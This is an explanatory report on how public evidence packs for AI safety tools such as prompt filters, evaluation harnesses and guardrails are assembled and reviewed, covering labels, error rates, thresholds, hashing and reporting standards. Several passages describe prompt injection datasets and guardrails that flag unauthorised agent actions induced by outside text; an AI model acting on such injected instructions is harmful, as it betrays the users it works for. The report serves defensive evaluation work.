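# Public evidence packs for AI safety tools: how they are built, and what reviewers can conclude from them

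## What is an evidence pack for an AI safety tool, and who reviews it?

An AI safety tool is software meant to detect, block, measure or document unsafe behaviour by an AI system. Companies, university groups and government institutes build these tools, and increasingly they publish evidence for their claims about them. An evidence pack is the published bundle of that evidence, such as test data, code, logs, results and sometimes a report written by outsiders. The name is informal and not standardised, and others are in use. For example, *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026), an audit of software that confirms security vulnerabilities, calls its own release "open evidence bundles".

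### Three kinds of safety tool

A prompt filter checks each request before it reaches a language model and refuses those it classifies as harmful. Most filters check only the prompt, though some also check the model's answer. Developers usually claim that their filter stops attacks and does not interfere with ordinary use.

A harness runs a model through a set of tasks and scores the results. One example is *Inspect*, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models. Its building blocks are datasets, agents, tools and scorers, and it comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. A harness scores other systems but doesn't block anything, so the claim that needs support is that its scores are correct.

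A vulnerability checker fits the definition less neatly, because it deals with flaws in ordinary software. It is relevant to AI because language-model agents now write short programs meant to trigger a known security flaw, and somebody has to establish whether they triggered that flaw. The checker runs the program, looks for a signal such as a crash or a printed marker, and returns a verdict.

### Why the tools themselves need checking

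In December 2023 the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, published *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a survey of AI governance tools, a broader class that includes questionnaires and procurement guidance as well as software. *Risky Analysis* reviewed more than 30 items from governments and international organisations, 18 of which met its definition of such a tool. Seven of the 18 mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one measuring method that scholars had criticised as unsuited to the job. The methods were SHAP and LIME, which try to explain why a model gave a particular output, and the US "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from hiring law that treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. Programmers had turned the rule into code and applied it well outside American hiring.

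Kaye and Dixon counted mentions in documents; they did not run the tools and measure failures. One of the seven was a set of Chilean bidding terms that named LIME as a possible explanation method, while another, Singapore's AI Verify, was software with a built-in SHAP plug-in. The 18 tools in the survey were also hand-picked, so they can't yield a rate for governance tools in general. The survey did document that public bodies were passing on measuring instruments without consistent quality checks, and Kaye and Dixon warned that the result could be a "false sense of confidence". Another of the seven was the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, run by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. This catalogue, the kind of publication that worried Kaye and Dixon, now lists a safety harness, Inspect.

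Later papers report the measured failures that the 2023 survey lacked. *Position* (2026) describes a fault in its own 3,700-line harness for comparing AI agents, where a mismatch between two parts of the code silently recorded every script failure as a success. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of harnesses in general use, describes a scoring routine for a social-bias test that assumed the "unknown" answers would always be at fixed positions in the data. In one layout of the dataset they were not, and the harness misclassified more than 8,000 items without any error message. Both faults would have produced plausible scores. For this reason, *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) treats the harness as the system under test and the model as only a source of its inputs.

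### What the pack consists of

Each item in a pack is an artifact. The ACM, a professional society that publishes many computing journals and conference proceedings, lists software, scripts, input datasets and raw experimental data as examples in *Artifact Review and Badging*. Chen's bundles contain test protocols fixed before the runs, decisions on which papers to include, sheets of claims, and an execution log for every case.

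This report uses fixed terms for several items that go by different names in different evidence packs. A claim inventory lists every claim the developer makes, along with the artifacts a reader needs to check each one. A per-item record stores the input, output, label and score for one test case. Without a full set of these records, a reader cannot recount the totals and has to take them on trust. A scope statement describes the system version, test environment and components to which a result applies. A claim boundary states in words where the evidence stops supporting a claim. For example, if a developer tested version 2 of a filter only on English prompts, the scope statement would record that, and the claim boundary could be "these results do not cover prompts in other languages."

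### Ground truth

To count a tool's errors, you need to know the right answer for each test item. This answer is called the ground truth, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* defines as "information that is known to be true". How well the right answer is known depends on the kind of tool.

A fairly hard test for a vulnerability checker is to run the same attack program on the flawed version of the software and on the version its maintainers repaired. The signal should appear only on the flawed version. Chen did this with cases from a published benchmark of 102 vulnerabilities and reached a verdict on 30 of them. In 20 of those, the signal persisted on the repaired version. One attack on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had looked successful because it caused the expected kind of crash. But the repaired version crashed too, because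 the attack program passed the library an empty argument, which can crash any version. Chen also ran 19 negative controls, test cases with harmless input on which a valid method should report nothing. Seven of them triggered a report anyway.

A prompt has no repaired version, so someone must judge whether it is harmful, and careful people differ. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel 1,275 prompts from an existing safety dataset. The new labels matched the old ones for 72% of the prompts. The annotators' agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers had picked prompts on which a classifier was unsure, so agreement on everyday requests should be higher. But attackers write difficult prompts on purpose, and a filter is most useful on those.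 In an example from *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), a user asks what it normally costs to pay off the referee of a girls' school soccer match. Language models acting as annotators split almost exactly in half over the exchange, a disagreement hidden by the dataset's single ground-truth label of "safe".

Harnesses often use a language model for the judging as well. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four such judges on four benchmarks in *Judge Reliability Harness* and found none uniformly reliable. Reformatting or paraphrasing the same answer could be enough to change a judge's verdict.

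### Detection rate and false positive rate

Once every item has a label, two fractions describe how a filter or checker performs:

- detection rate = harmful items flagged ÷ all harmful items
- false positive rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items

Papers also call the detection rate sensitivity or recall, and report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. Some, such as *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), report the false negative rate instead of the detection rate. The false negative rate is the share of harmful prompts that a filter lets through, so it equals one minus the detection rate.

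Neither fraction means much alone, because a filter that refuses everything has a detection rate of 100%. In Chen's audit, the checks built into the benchmark had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 45%, which means a false positive rate of 55%. They raised the alarm almost as often without the flaw as with it, so an alarm was very weak evidence of the flaw. Chen calls these results exploratory, and the case-level figures come largely from a single benchmark.

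An invented example will serve from here on. A developer has built a prompt filter and tested it on 500 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, with these results:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Harmless prompts | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The tool blocked 480 of the 500 harmful prompts, a detection rate of 96%, and refused 20 of the 1,000 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 2%. The developer generated the harmful prompts from 50 templates, with ten variants of each. The headline on the developer's website is "stops 96% of attacks".

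For any such test, reviewers can also ask whether the developer saw the items while building the tool. A held-out test uses items withheld from the developers until the tool is final.

### Construct validity

The table counts blocked prompts, but the headline is about attacks. Whether blocked prompts are a good measure of attacks is a question of construct validity, a term from psychology for whether a test measures what it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Intelligence and safety are both constructs.

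*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, which found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. The concept applies equally to safety tools, since it concerns the relation between a test and a claim, whatever is being tested. However, the percentage describes only tests of models, not tests of safety tools such as filters or checkers.

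*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompts labelled malicious were the ones that led to harmful answers, using about 6,000 prompts and seven openly available language models. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful answer from at least one model. Across all 41,944 prompt-answer pairs, the label on the prompt matched the label on the answer 50.46% of the time, with a kappa of 0.06. A filter that matched the prompt labels perfectly would therefore refuse many requests that the model behind it would have handled safely.

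Part of that gap comes from the labels. Only one of the four source datasets uses "malicious" to mean a request for something harmful. Two others use it to mean prompt injection, an attempt to insert instructions that override the system's own, and the fourth contributes only harmless requests. By the paper's counts, injections make up 2,658 of the 3,178 malicious prompts. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the two meanings differ. An injection attempt can lead to nothing harmful, so the low agreement partly reflects a comparison of two different things, which is a problem of construct validity. The invented headline is ambiguous in the same way, since "attack" could mean a prompt that asks for harm or one that would have obtained it.

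### Four readers

Different reviewers see different parts of a pack. A conference reviewer sees the paper, which for the invented filter contains the 96% figure, whatever description of the test set the developer chose to include, and the argument connecting them. Reviewing the code and data is usually a separate step. ACM describes it as an additional review that authors agree to, with badges for work that meets the standard.

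An artifact evaluator has the code and the data. At SC22, a 2022 supercomputing conference, evaluators awarded badges to the artifacts of papers already accepted. Under a reviewing guide from cTuning (2020), a foundation that develops methods for such evaluations, evaluators check whether they can validate the paper's key results with the artifacts provided, and they report crashes and other unexpected behaviour. They usually also ask the authors to show the artifact working on a different platform or with different data. An evaluator of the invented filter would open the file of harmful prompts and notice the 50 templates, which a reader of the paper might never learn about.

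A commissioned external reviewer works for the developer, or by agreement with it, and sees some confidential material, such as internal logs or an unreleased version of the tool. The reviewer then writes an external reviewer report, which the public can read, though some of the evidence behind it stays confidential. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body rather than a hired reviewer, wrote about outside evaluation of AI models before February 2025. It said the value of this work was in independently verifying companies' claims, but that the science was "too nascent" to certify a system as safe.

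The public reader can use only what the developer put online, and only while it stays there. This reader can in principle do everything an artifact evaluator does, but links sometimes stop working. Two of the repositories in Chen's audit, hosted on a service for anonymous peer review, were reachable at the first check but had expired when Chen went to download them.

### Repeating, reproducing, replicating

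The ACM distinguishes between repeating, reproducing and replicating a result. The filter's developer repeats the result by running the same test again and getting 480 blocked prompts again. A different team reproduces it by getting the same result with the developer's own prompts and scripts, or replicates it by getting the same result with artifacts the team made itself.

The ACM wrote these definitions for research experiments in general, and the last one needs adjusting for safety tools. Taken literally, it means the second team would have to build its own filter, so the result would be about a different product. When the claim is about one particular tool, the second team tests that same tool but makes its own prompts, labels and scoring code.

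Badges on older papers are easy to misread because, until 2020, the ACM used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round. It swapped the terms after discussions with NISO, a standards organisation, to bring computing into line with other sciences (ACM, *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). The ACM did not change badges already on papers, so a paper marked "replicated" in 2019 had its results confirmed with the authors' own artifacts, which the ACM now calls "reproduced".

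## What goes into a pack, and how is it assembled?

A developer assembles part of a pack before the test and part afterwards. The order matters because some decisions, such as the score above which a filter blocks a prompt, are good evidence only if the developer made them without knowing the results. The steps below follow that order, with the invented prompt filter as the example.

### The claim inventory

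The developer starts by listing every claim the pack has to support. Research conferences already ask for something similar. USENIX, an association that runs computer systems and security conferences, has a template in which authors seeking certain badges list their paper's major claims and explain how to reproduce each one. POPL, a programming languages conference, recommends listing all of a paper's claims. A safety tool's list also has to include claims on the developer's website, which conference reviewers don't see.

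HOL publishes an inventory of claims about HOL Guard, its product for reviewing and blocking the actions of AI coding agents on a user's computer. Each of the 31 entries has an identifier, a status and an expiry date. HOL marks 25 as verified, five as needing confirmation and one as retracted. The expiry dates are a good idea, since a claim about software can become false with the next release. However, most of the entries are about things like the product's name, prices and download counts, and none gives a detection rate, which is what a buyer cares about most.

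Claims that failed their test should stay on the list. *PEN-STACK* (2026), which describes software for AI agents that design changes to genomes, includes a ledger with a verdict for each claim. One entry, on whether a component trained on mouse data works for humans, has the verdict "NULL".

### The tool and the protocol

Next the developer specifies exactly what is being tested, which for a filter means the version, the settings and the decision threshold. HOL's *How the AI Coding Agent Runtime Security Benchmark Works* requires testers to install the build from a specific commit (a saved state of the source code) and treats an older build as a different product. Settings can include a prompt. When the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compared filters, it ran two general language models with a classifier prompt it wrote itself, and it labels those results as an exploratory baseline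 rather than official configurations.

A guardrail's detection rate can depend heavily on the threshold for flagging an action, so any claim about that rate has to include the threshold. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied guardrails for AI agents that use tools such as email or a banking interface. One kind of guardrail scores each proposed action by how much the user's request influenced it compared with outside text. The researchers scored 48 authorised actions and 48 matching unauthorised ones, built from 24 base cases. With a Llama model computing the scores, a threshold of zero flagged 36 of the unauthorised actions (75%), but also 30 of the authorised ones. On the same scores, a threshold that flagged none of the authorised actions caught only 12 of the unauthorised ones (25%).

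The developer also writes the test protocol before the run. It states which items the developer will test, how many times, which metric counts, what result would be a pass, and what happens to items on which the tool crashes. The open-source program falsify is for proving when a developer wrote such a protocol. The developer enters the metric, pass mark, random seed and a dataset identifier in a small file. The program then computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the file's contents, and a public registry can add a timestamp from an outside service.

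The timestamp shows that the file existed by a certain time. It does not show that the run came later, a limitation stated in the falsify documentation. A developer could run the test, see a score of 96%, and then register a pass mark of 95%. The documentation also includes an evaluation of a watermark for machine-generated text. Its developers registered six pass marks on 11 October 2026, before the main run, and four of the 12 outcomes missed their marks.

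A protocol fixed in advance also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Ahad and colleagues predicted that a guardrail called AttriGuard would make users lose more of the outcomes they had authorised when outside text contradicted them than when it agreed with them. The measured difference was in the opposite direction, and they reported it as their primary result.

### Test items and labels

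For every test item, the pack should record where it came from, who labelled it, and whether the tool's developers had used it before. The invented filter's 500 harmful prompts came from 50 templates, so each prompt needs a template number. Otherwise readers will take them for 500 separate attacks. Ahad and colleagues similarly derived 96 test conditions from 24 base cases, and they treated the 24 cases as the independent units in their analysis.

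At least two people should label each item separately, and the developer should publish the labelling instructions and how often the labellers agreed before settling their differences. The study by Ferrao and colleagues showed that agreement on difficult prompts is not necessarily high. The developer should also state in the pack whether the labellers worked for it.

If the developer splits one collection into data for building the tool and data for testing it, the pack needs the rule for the split. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), a study of safety in models that handle images and text, computes the split from a hash of each request's text. A reader can apply the rule to see where any item belongs, so nobody can move an awkward item out of the test set unnoticed. For the invented filter, hashing the template would be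 better, because hashing each prompt would put variants of one template on both sides of the split.

### Per-item records

During the run, the developer saves a record for every prompt. Crashes, timeouts and excluded items stay in the file, with a reason for each. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record format for AI systems that carry out research. The format includes rejected candidates because negative results and failed replications can otherwise disappear from the record. It was not designed for safety tools, but a filter's aborted runs can disappear in the same way.

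For some tools, the record needs an extra field showing whether the model attempted the action the tool is meant to stop. In HOL's live benchmark, 46 cases test whether Guard stops an AI agent from doing something it shouldn't. A case passes only if the model attempts the action and Guard stops it. If the model refuses by itself, Guard has nothing to stop, so counting the refusal as a success would credit Guard with the model's behaviour.

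### Scripts and the software environment

The pack should contain scripts that recompute every reported number from the per-item records. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, scripts generate all the tables and figures, and a separate check rereads every number quoted in the manuscript and stops at the first mismatch. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, has a ledger that links each sentence and table cell to a file and line. Every row has passed an automatic check, but independent human sign-off is still pending. The human check matters because a script can confirm that "96%" matches a cell in a table, but not that "stops 96% of attacks" fairly describes that result.

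Other people's computers will differ from the developer's, so the pack has to list the operating system, library versions, hardware and any random seeds. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires artifacts to work on other people's machines, which rules out file paths that exist only on one laptop. secartifacts' *Submission instructions*, which cover artifact evaluation for security conferences, also ask how much working time and computing time each experiment takes. Another secartifacts page warns against making people enter the same setting in several places, because they will eventually make a mistake.

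Reviewers may still be unable to do a full rerun if it needs a paid model or specialised hardware. Ahad and colleagues therefore also let them recompute the results from frozen records, which are files unchanged since the run, without calling a model. Reviewers with the necessary access can repeat the experiments from the beginning. Recomputing catches mistakes in the arithmetic and the reporting, but only a full rerun can show whether the guardrails behave the same way again.

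### The claim-to-artifact map

With the records and scripts in place, the developer can add to each claim the files behind it and the command that checks it. This turns the inventory into a claim-to-artifact map. The appendix of the paper by Ahad and colleagues contains one with seven entries, each connecting a table or figure, or a group of them, to frozen data and a deterministic check, one that gives the same answer every time. Three of the entries look like this in simplified form:

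| Result | Frozen evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An authorised action looks more like an attack when a needed value comes from a tool instead of the user | The 24 base cases and their scores | Recompute the score differences and confidence intervals |
| No single threshold cleanly separates authorised from unauthorised actions | Results for every threshold tried | Regenerate every row and compare the reported thresholds |
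| What the agent finally did with AttriGuard on or off | One row for each live run | Run the analysis program specified in advance |

A reader can use the map to check for missing rows. For the threshold result, Ahad and colleagues say they tried each of the 192 distinct values at which a decision could change, every interval between neighbouring values, both extremes, and zero. That should make 192 + 191 + 2 + 1 = 386 thresholds, the number they report for each scoring model. The live study had 14 tasks, three kinds of outside text, the guardrail on or off, and five repeats. That makes 420 runs, and the paper accounts for all of them.

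Readers can't use the count to detect runs made before the official study. It also doesn't show that the 24 constructed cases are typical of real use, and Ahad and colleagues don't claim that they are. They had no released code for part of one guardrail, CausalArmor, so they rebuilt its score from the published description. Readers can use the map to check the numbers from the rebuilt version, but not to establish that the original would have produced the same numbers.

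For the invented filter, suppose that the developer tested version 2.1 with a threshold of 0.7. Three rows of its map could be:

| Claim | Files | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.1, at threshold 0.7, blocks 480 of the 500 harmful test prompts (96%) | Settings file; harmful-prompt records with text, template number, label, score and decision | Script applies the threshold to the scores, recounts, and stops unless it gets 480 of 500 |
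| The same version and threshold refuse 20 of the 1,000 harmless test prompts (2%) | Settings file; harmless-prompt records with the same fields, apart from the template number | Script applies the threshold, recounts, and stops unless it gets 20 of 1,000 |
| "Stops 96% of attacks" | None. The developer would need to define "attack" and record what the model answers without the filter | None. Reword or withdraw the claim |

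The last row is probably the most useful because a developer who tries to fill it in will discover before publication that no file supports the headline claim.

### Hashing the files

When the files are final, the developer hashes them, usually with SHA-256. This public algorithm turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, called a hash, which is normally written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

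A SHA-256 manifest lists the name and hash of each file in the pack. A reader downloads the pack, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If the developer had since changed one prompt's result from "let through" to "blocked", the hash of the harmful-prompt file would no longer match.

This works only if the reader has a trustworthy copy of the manifest, because a developer who can edit the data can also recompute the hashes and replace the manifest. *Correct Now, Insufficient Later* (2026), a study of how AI systems compress earlier text, prints the hashes of its data files in the paper, where a later change would be easier to notice. It still calls the manifest "an integrity check, not a trusted timestamp or third-party attestation". An outside timestamp can show that the manifest existed by a certain date, and a digital signature can show which key signed it.

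A hashing algorithm processes whatever bytes it receives, so matching hashes don't show that a pack's contents are correct, complete or fairly selected. The files would still match the manifest if the labellers got 30 prompts wrong, if the developer deleted 100 prompts the tool had missed before hashing, or if the developer tried three test sets and kept the easiest one. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, an audit rehashed the 12 log files behind the results and all 12 matched. That is good evidence that those 12 files are intact, but this kind of check can't show whether other runs took place.

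### Integrity and claims in Assay

Assay is an open-source toolkit that records what an AI application does and packages the records for outsiders. According to Assay's *Reviewable evidence packets for AI system claims*, each pack contains the records, a SHA-256 manifest, a signature, and two versions of the verification result, one for machines and one for people. The verifier checks whether the files have changed since signing, and separately whether the records meet the standards that the operator declared. It reports the outcome as an exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes and that other software can act on:

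| Exit code | Integrity | Claims | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pass | Pass | The files are unchanged and meet the declared standards |
| 1 | Pass | Fail | The files are unchanged but miss a declared standard |
| 2 | Fail | Not applicable | Someone changed the files after signing, or the pack is broken |
| 3 | Not applicable | Not applicable | The input was wrong, for example because a file was missing |

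Assay's *AI evidence that's harder to fake and easier to verify* describes two demonstrations. In one, someone changes "gpt-4" to "gpt-5" in a signed record, and the verifier returns 2. In the other, someone switches to a different model and removes a required safety check before the run. The records are accurate but don't meet the declared standard, so the verifier returns 1. Separate results are good practice because a single "fail" would leave a reader unsure whether the system had misbehaved or the evidence had changed.

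The "claims" that Assay checks are limited to things like the types of records, their number and the values in their fields. A pass for the invented filter could mean that all 1,500 prompts have a record, but it would not show whether the labels were right. By default, the records contain hashes of prompts and responses instead of the text, so a reader could not relabel them. A developer who wants per-item records in the sense used in this report has to turn on full capture.

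According to Assay's documentation, an operator using the basic setup can still fabricate an entire run, and a valid signature does not prove that the signer had the authority to sign. Keeping the signing key away from individual developers and using an outside timestamp both make fraud harder. But Assay's *What can an enterprise buyer actually verify about an AI product?* calls an artifact with a passing result "trustworthy as-is". This goes too far, because a fabricated run can pass.

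### Archiving and corrections

The developer should deposit the finished pack somewhere that keeps dated versions. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026), which proposes a protocol for publishing checkable research records, has its files on Zenodo, a public research archive. Version 0.2.0 contains a later correction, but version 0.1.0 remains unchanged, so anyone who relied on it can still see what it contained. An anonymous review link is a poor substitute because it can expire.

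Readers also need a way to report mistakes and see what the developer did about them. HOL's *Corrections and retractions* lists three resolved corrections. One retracts the claim that Guard supported the coding tool Windsurf. HOL had started calling that product Devin, but found no Devin support in Guard's code, so it removed the claim instead of updating the name. HOL gives no average time for resolving a correction because its old records don't reliably show when each report arrived. A developer who wants to publish that figure has to record the date of each report from the beginning.

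### Two examples of practice

The packages from Mozilla.ai and HOL show how developers organise evidence. Neither is evidence that the tools work.

Mozilla.ai, Mozilla's AI company, maintains *any-guardrail*, software that lets users switch between filters without rewriting their code. According to its *Benchmarks & Model Cards* page, two published scores are comparable only if they come from the same dataset and revision, the same metric and harness, the same way of mapping labels, and the same policy for setting the threshold. Software enforces this rule by grouping the scores and never comparing them across groups.

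The threshold policy is easy to overlook, but it affects whether scores are comparable. F1, a common metric for filters, combines the detection rate with the share of flagged items that are harmful. One developer might report F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5, while another reports the best F1 that any threshold achieved on the test data, which gives the second developer an advantage. Under Mozilla.ai's rule, the two numbers never appear in the same ranking. A missing score appears as a dash rather than a zero, so an untested filter doesn't look like one that failed.

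The software also has a field for contamination, meaning that a filter trained on the test data. In the example on the *Benchmarks & Model Cards* page, a filter scores 0.91 on a dataset it trained on. Contamination is not among the conditions that have to match, so two filters could meet all of them even if only one had trained on the test data. A reader has to check that field separately.

HOL's replication package, dated 9 August 2026, is for outsiders who want to repeat HOL's work. HOL's *Independent Validation Program* lists the package's contents: a benchmark program with test scenarios, a description of the data format, the methodology and its limitations, a protocol for a separate study of AI recommendations, instructions for hashing files, and a route for corrections. HOL tells reviewers to keep disagreements and null results. When HOL published the page, it had the package ready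 but had not sent it to anyone. HOL says that repackaging cannot make its own test data "independent".

HOL's *Guard Research* page from August describes a small benchmark with 11 scenarios, four security policies and five coding agents, which multiply to 220 results. But HOL explains that all five agents share one set of rules, so there are at most 44 distinct combinations of scenario and policy. The benchmark program works out what each documented policy would do with fake data, and its timing figures are placeholders. Reproducing all 220 rows confirms that the program works as described, but provides no evidence about whether Guard stops a real attack. HOL acknowledges this and has since designed a live test with 158 scenarios, but it had not published a scored run of that test as of 23 October 2026.

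### What a complete-looking pack can hide

A pack can contain everything described above and still mislead readers, most simply by leaving out runs. Suppose the invented filter catches 94% of harmful prompts on average. On a fresh set of 500 unrelated harmful prompts, it has about a 3% chance of catching 480 or more. If the developer tries 20 such sets, the chance that at least one reaches 480 is nearly 50%. The developer could publish that set alone, with complete records, working scripts and a valid manifest. Registering the protocol in advance helps only if readers can also find the registrations for the other 19 attempts.

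A developer can also choose the threshold after looking at the test results. In the study by Ahad and colleagues, with a Gemma model computing the scores, a threshold of zero flagged 44 of the 48 unauthorised actions and 35 of the 48 authorised ones. The threshold with the best balance on the same data flagged 19 of the unauthorised actions and none of the authorised ones. The researchers publish results for the whole range of thresholds, describe that one as chosen after the fact, and recommend none. A vendor could publish only the results for that threshold and call it the product's normal setting. Reviewers couldn't tell from the files how the vendor had chosen it, and the product would probably perform worse on new data. Choosing the threshold on separate data avoids the problem, but reviewers need evidence that the developer did so.

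The labels are harder to check when the tool's authors wrote them. Suppose the invented filter's developer reviews the 20 harmful prompts it let through and decides that ten were harmless. The detection rate rises from 96% to 98%, because the filter now catches 480 of 490 harmful prompts. The false positive rate also falls slightly, to 20 of 1,010. Some of the new labels may be reasonable, but the developer had an incentive to review the misses and not the 480 prompts the filter caught. Two employees following the same instructions could agree on every new label even if some were wrong. Outsiders would need the original labels in the pack to see the changes, and the text of the prompts to judge them.

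## What should be reported, and how much of it is?

Readers can spot a missing run or an unstated threshold only if they know what a complete report contains. Researchers and governments have drawn up several reporting checklists, but they wrote them for tests of AI models rather than safety tools. The developer of a filter can therefore use most of the questions but has to change some and add others.

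### STREAM

Several leading AI companies publish a model report, also called a model card or system card, when they release a new model. These reports often include tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposed a standard for reporting those tests. The team of eight came from the research groups METR, SecureBio and GovAI and from Stanford University, with one independent researcher. They consulted 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

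The standard starts with chemical and biological tests because security agencies and police forces already know that kind of misuse well. There also seemed to be more agreement than in other fields about which capabilities would be dangerous. The standard's developers expect it to extend fairly easily to areas such as cybersecurity.

STREAM's checklist has 28 questions in six groups. The last column below adapts each group to a prompt filter and is not part of the standard.

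| Group | What a model report should state | Counterpart for a prompt filter |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat behind the test, the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer | The attacks the filter should stop, the pass mark, and a sample prompt |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, the origin of the grading criteria, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed | The number of prompts and templates, the labelling instructions, and how well labellers agreed |
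| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safety measures active during the test, and the methods for drawing out the model's abilities | The filter's version and settings, and how hard the testers tried to get past it |
| Performance | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Detection rate and false positive rate, their uncertainty, and results at other thresholds |
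| Baseline | Human scores on the same test, or another comparison and the reason for choosing it | Scores of another filter, or of a simple keyword list, on the same prompts |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would overturn it, forecasts, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements | The claim, and the result that would make the developer withdraw it |

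Elicitation changes most when the test is of a filter rather than a model. For a model, elicitation means getting it to show what it can do, because a poor prompt can make a capable model look harmless. For a filter, the attackers' performance matters, because a weak filter looks strong if testers try only crude attacks. The question about active safety measures also changes. A filter is one of the test conditions in a model report, but in its own evidence pack it is what the developer is testing, and the model behind it is one of the conditions.

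A developer can answer every question and still have run a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM addresses the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test or the conclusions. For example, the developer of the invented filter could truthfully report 500 test items, even though the prompts came from only 50 templates.

When an answer could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave the details out of the public report, give them to an independent party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party.

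### Three model reports compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared three model reports from that spring with the STREAM standard, which all three researchers had helped write. The reports were OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers separately marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, with a written reason. All three researchers then settled disagreements together, in a few cases by majority vote, and invited the companies to object.

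Reed and colleagues count 23 criteria in their results, not 28. The two totals agree if each set of alternative questions, such as those for human and automatic grading, counts as one criterion. Sixteen of the 23 were met at least partially by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven. These included a sample question, full details of elicitation, and a concrete result that would overturn the developer's conclusion.

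The reporting on each individual test scored lower than this combined total. OpenAI's report at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

A small detail, such as which version of a test was used, can change what readers conclude. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model finds problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older model o1. A reader would reasonably infer that o3 was no better at this work. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires finding every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version may have been unable to detect the difference between them. OpenAI stated which version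 it had used but didn't explain how the choice could affect the result, though SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The comparison on the virology test was imperfect because the humans had taken the harder version. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but didn't publish a sample, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or recalling facts.

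These were among the most detailed model reports of their time, and a broader sample would probably have scored lower. They also appeared before STREAM, so the comparison can't show whether the standard has changed what companies publish.

### Evaluation Cards

Reed and colleagues read three reports by hand. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built software that examines public test results on a much larger scale. It collects scores from leaderboards, test harnesses and outside contributors, matches the different names people use for the same model or benchmark, and shows readers what information is missing. The researchers based its fields on a review of 52 papers and also interviewed people who run or use evaluations. The abstract reports 10 interviews, but the body reports 12.

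The software traces each score to a specific part of a benchmark. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced questions in a collection called MATH-500. The same practice would help with filters, since a score for "attacks" may come from only one type of attack.

Each score then gets up to four signals:

| Signal | What a reader learns | How the software works it out | Main weakness |
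|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether basic settings for a rerun are available | Looks for the temperature (how random the model's answers are) and the maximum answer length, plus three more fields for tests of AI agents | Ignores random seeds and hardware |
| Completeness | How much documentation the benchmark has | Calculates the filled share of 28 fields | Measures whether documentation exists, not whether the test is rigorous |
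| Provenance | Who reported the score, and which risks the benchmark carries | Reads whether the reporter is the model's developer or an outsider, and copies risk labels from the benchmark's record | Relies on reporters to describe their own relationship to the developer |
| Comparability | Whether scores from different setups or reporters agree | Flags differences above 5% and lists the settings that differ | Ignores sampling error, so some flagged differences may be noise |

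The software gives no grades and sets no pass mark. A partly filled record still appears, with its gaps visible.

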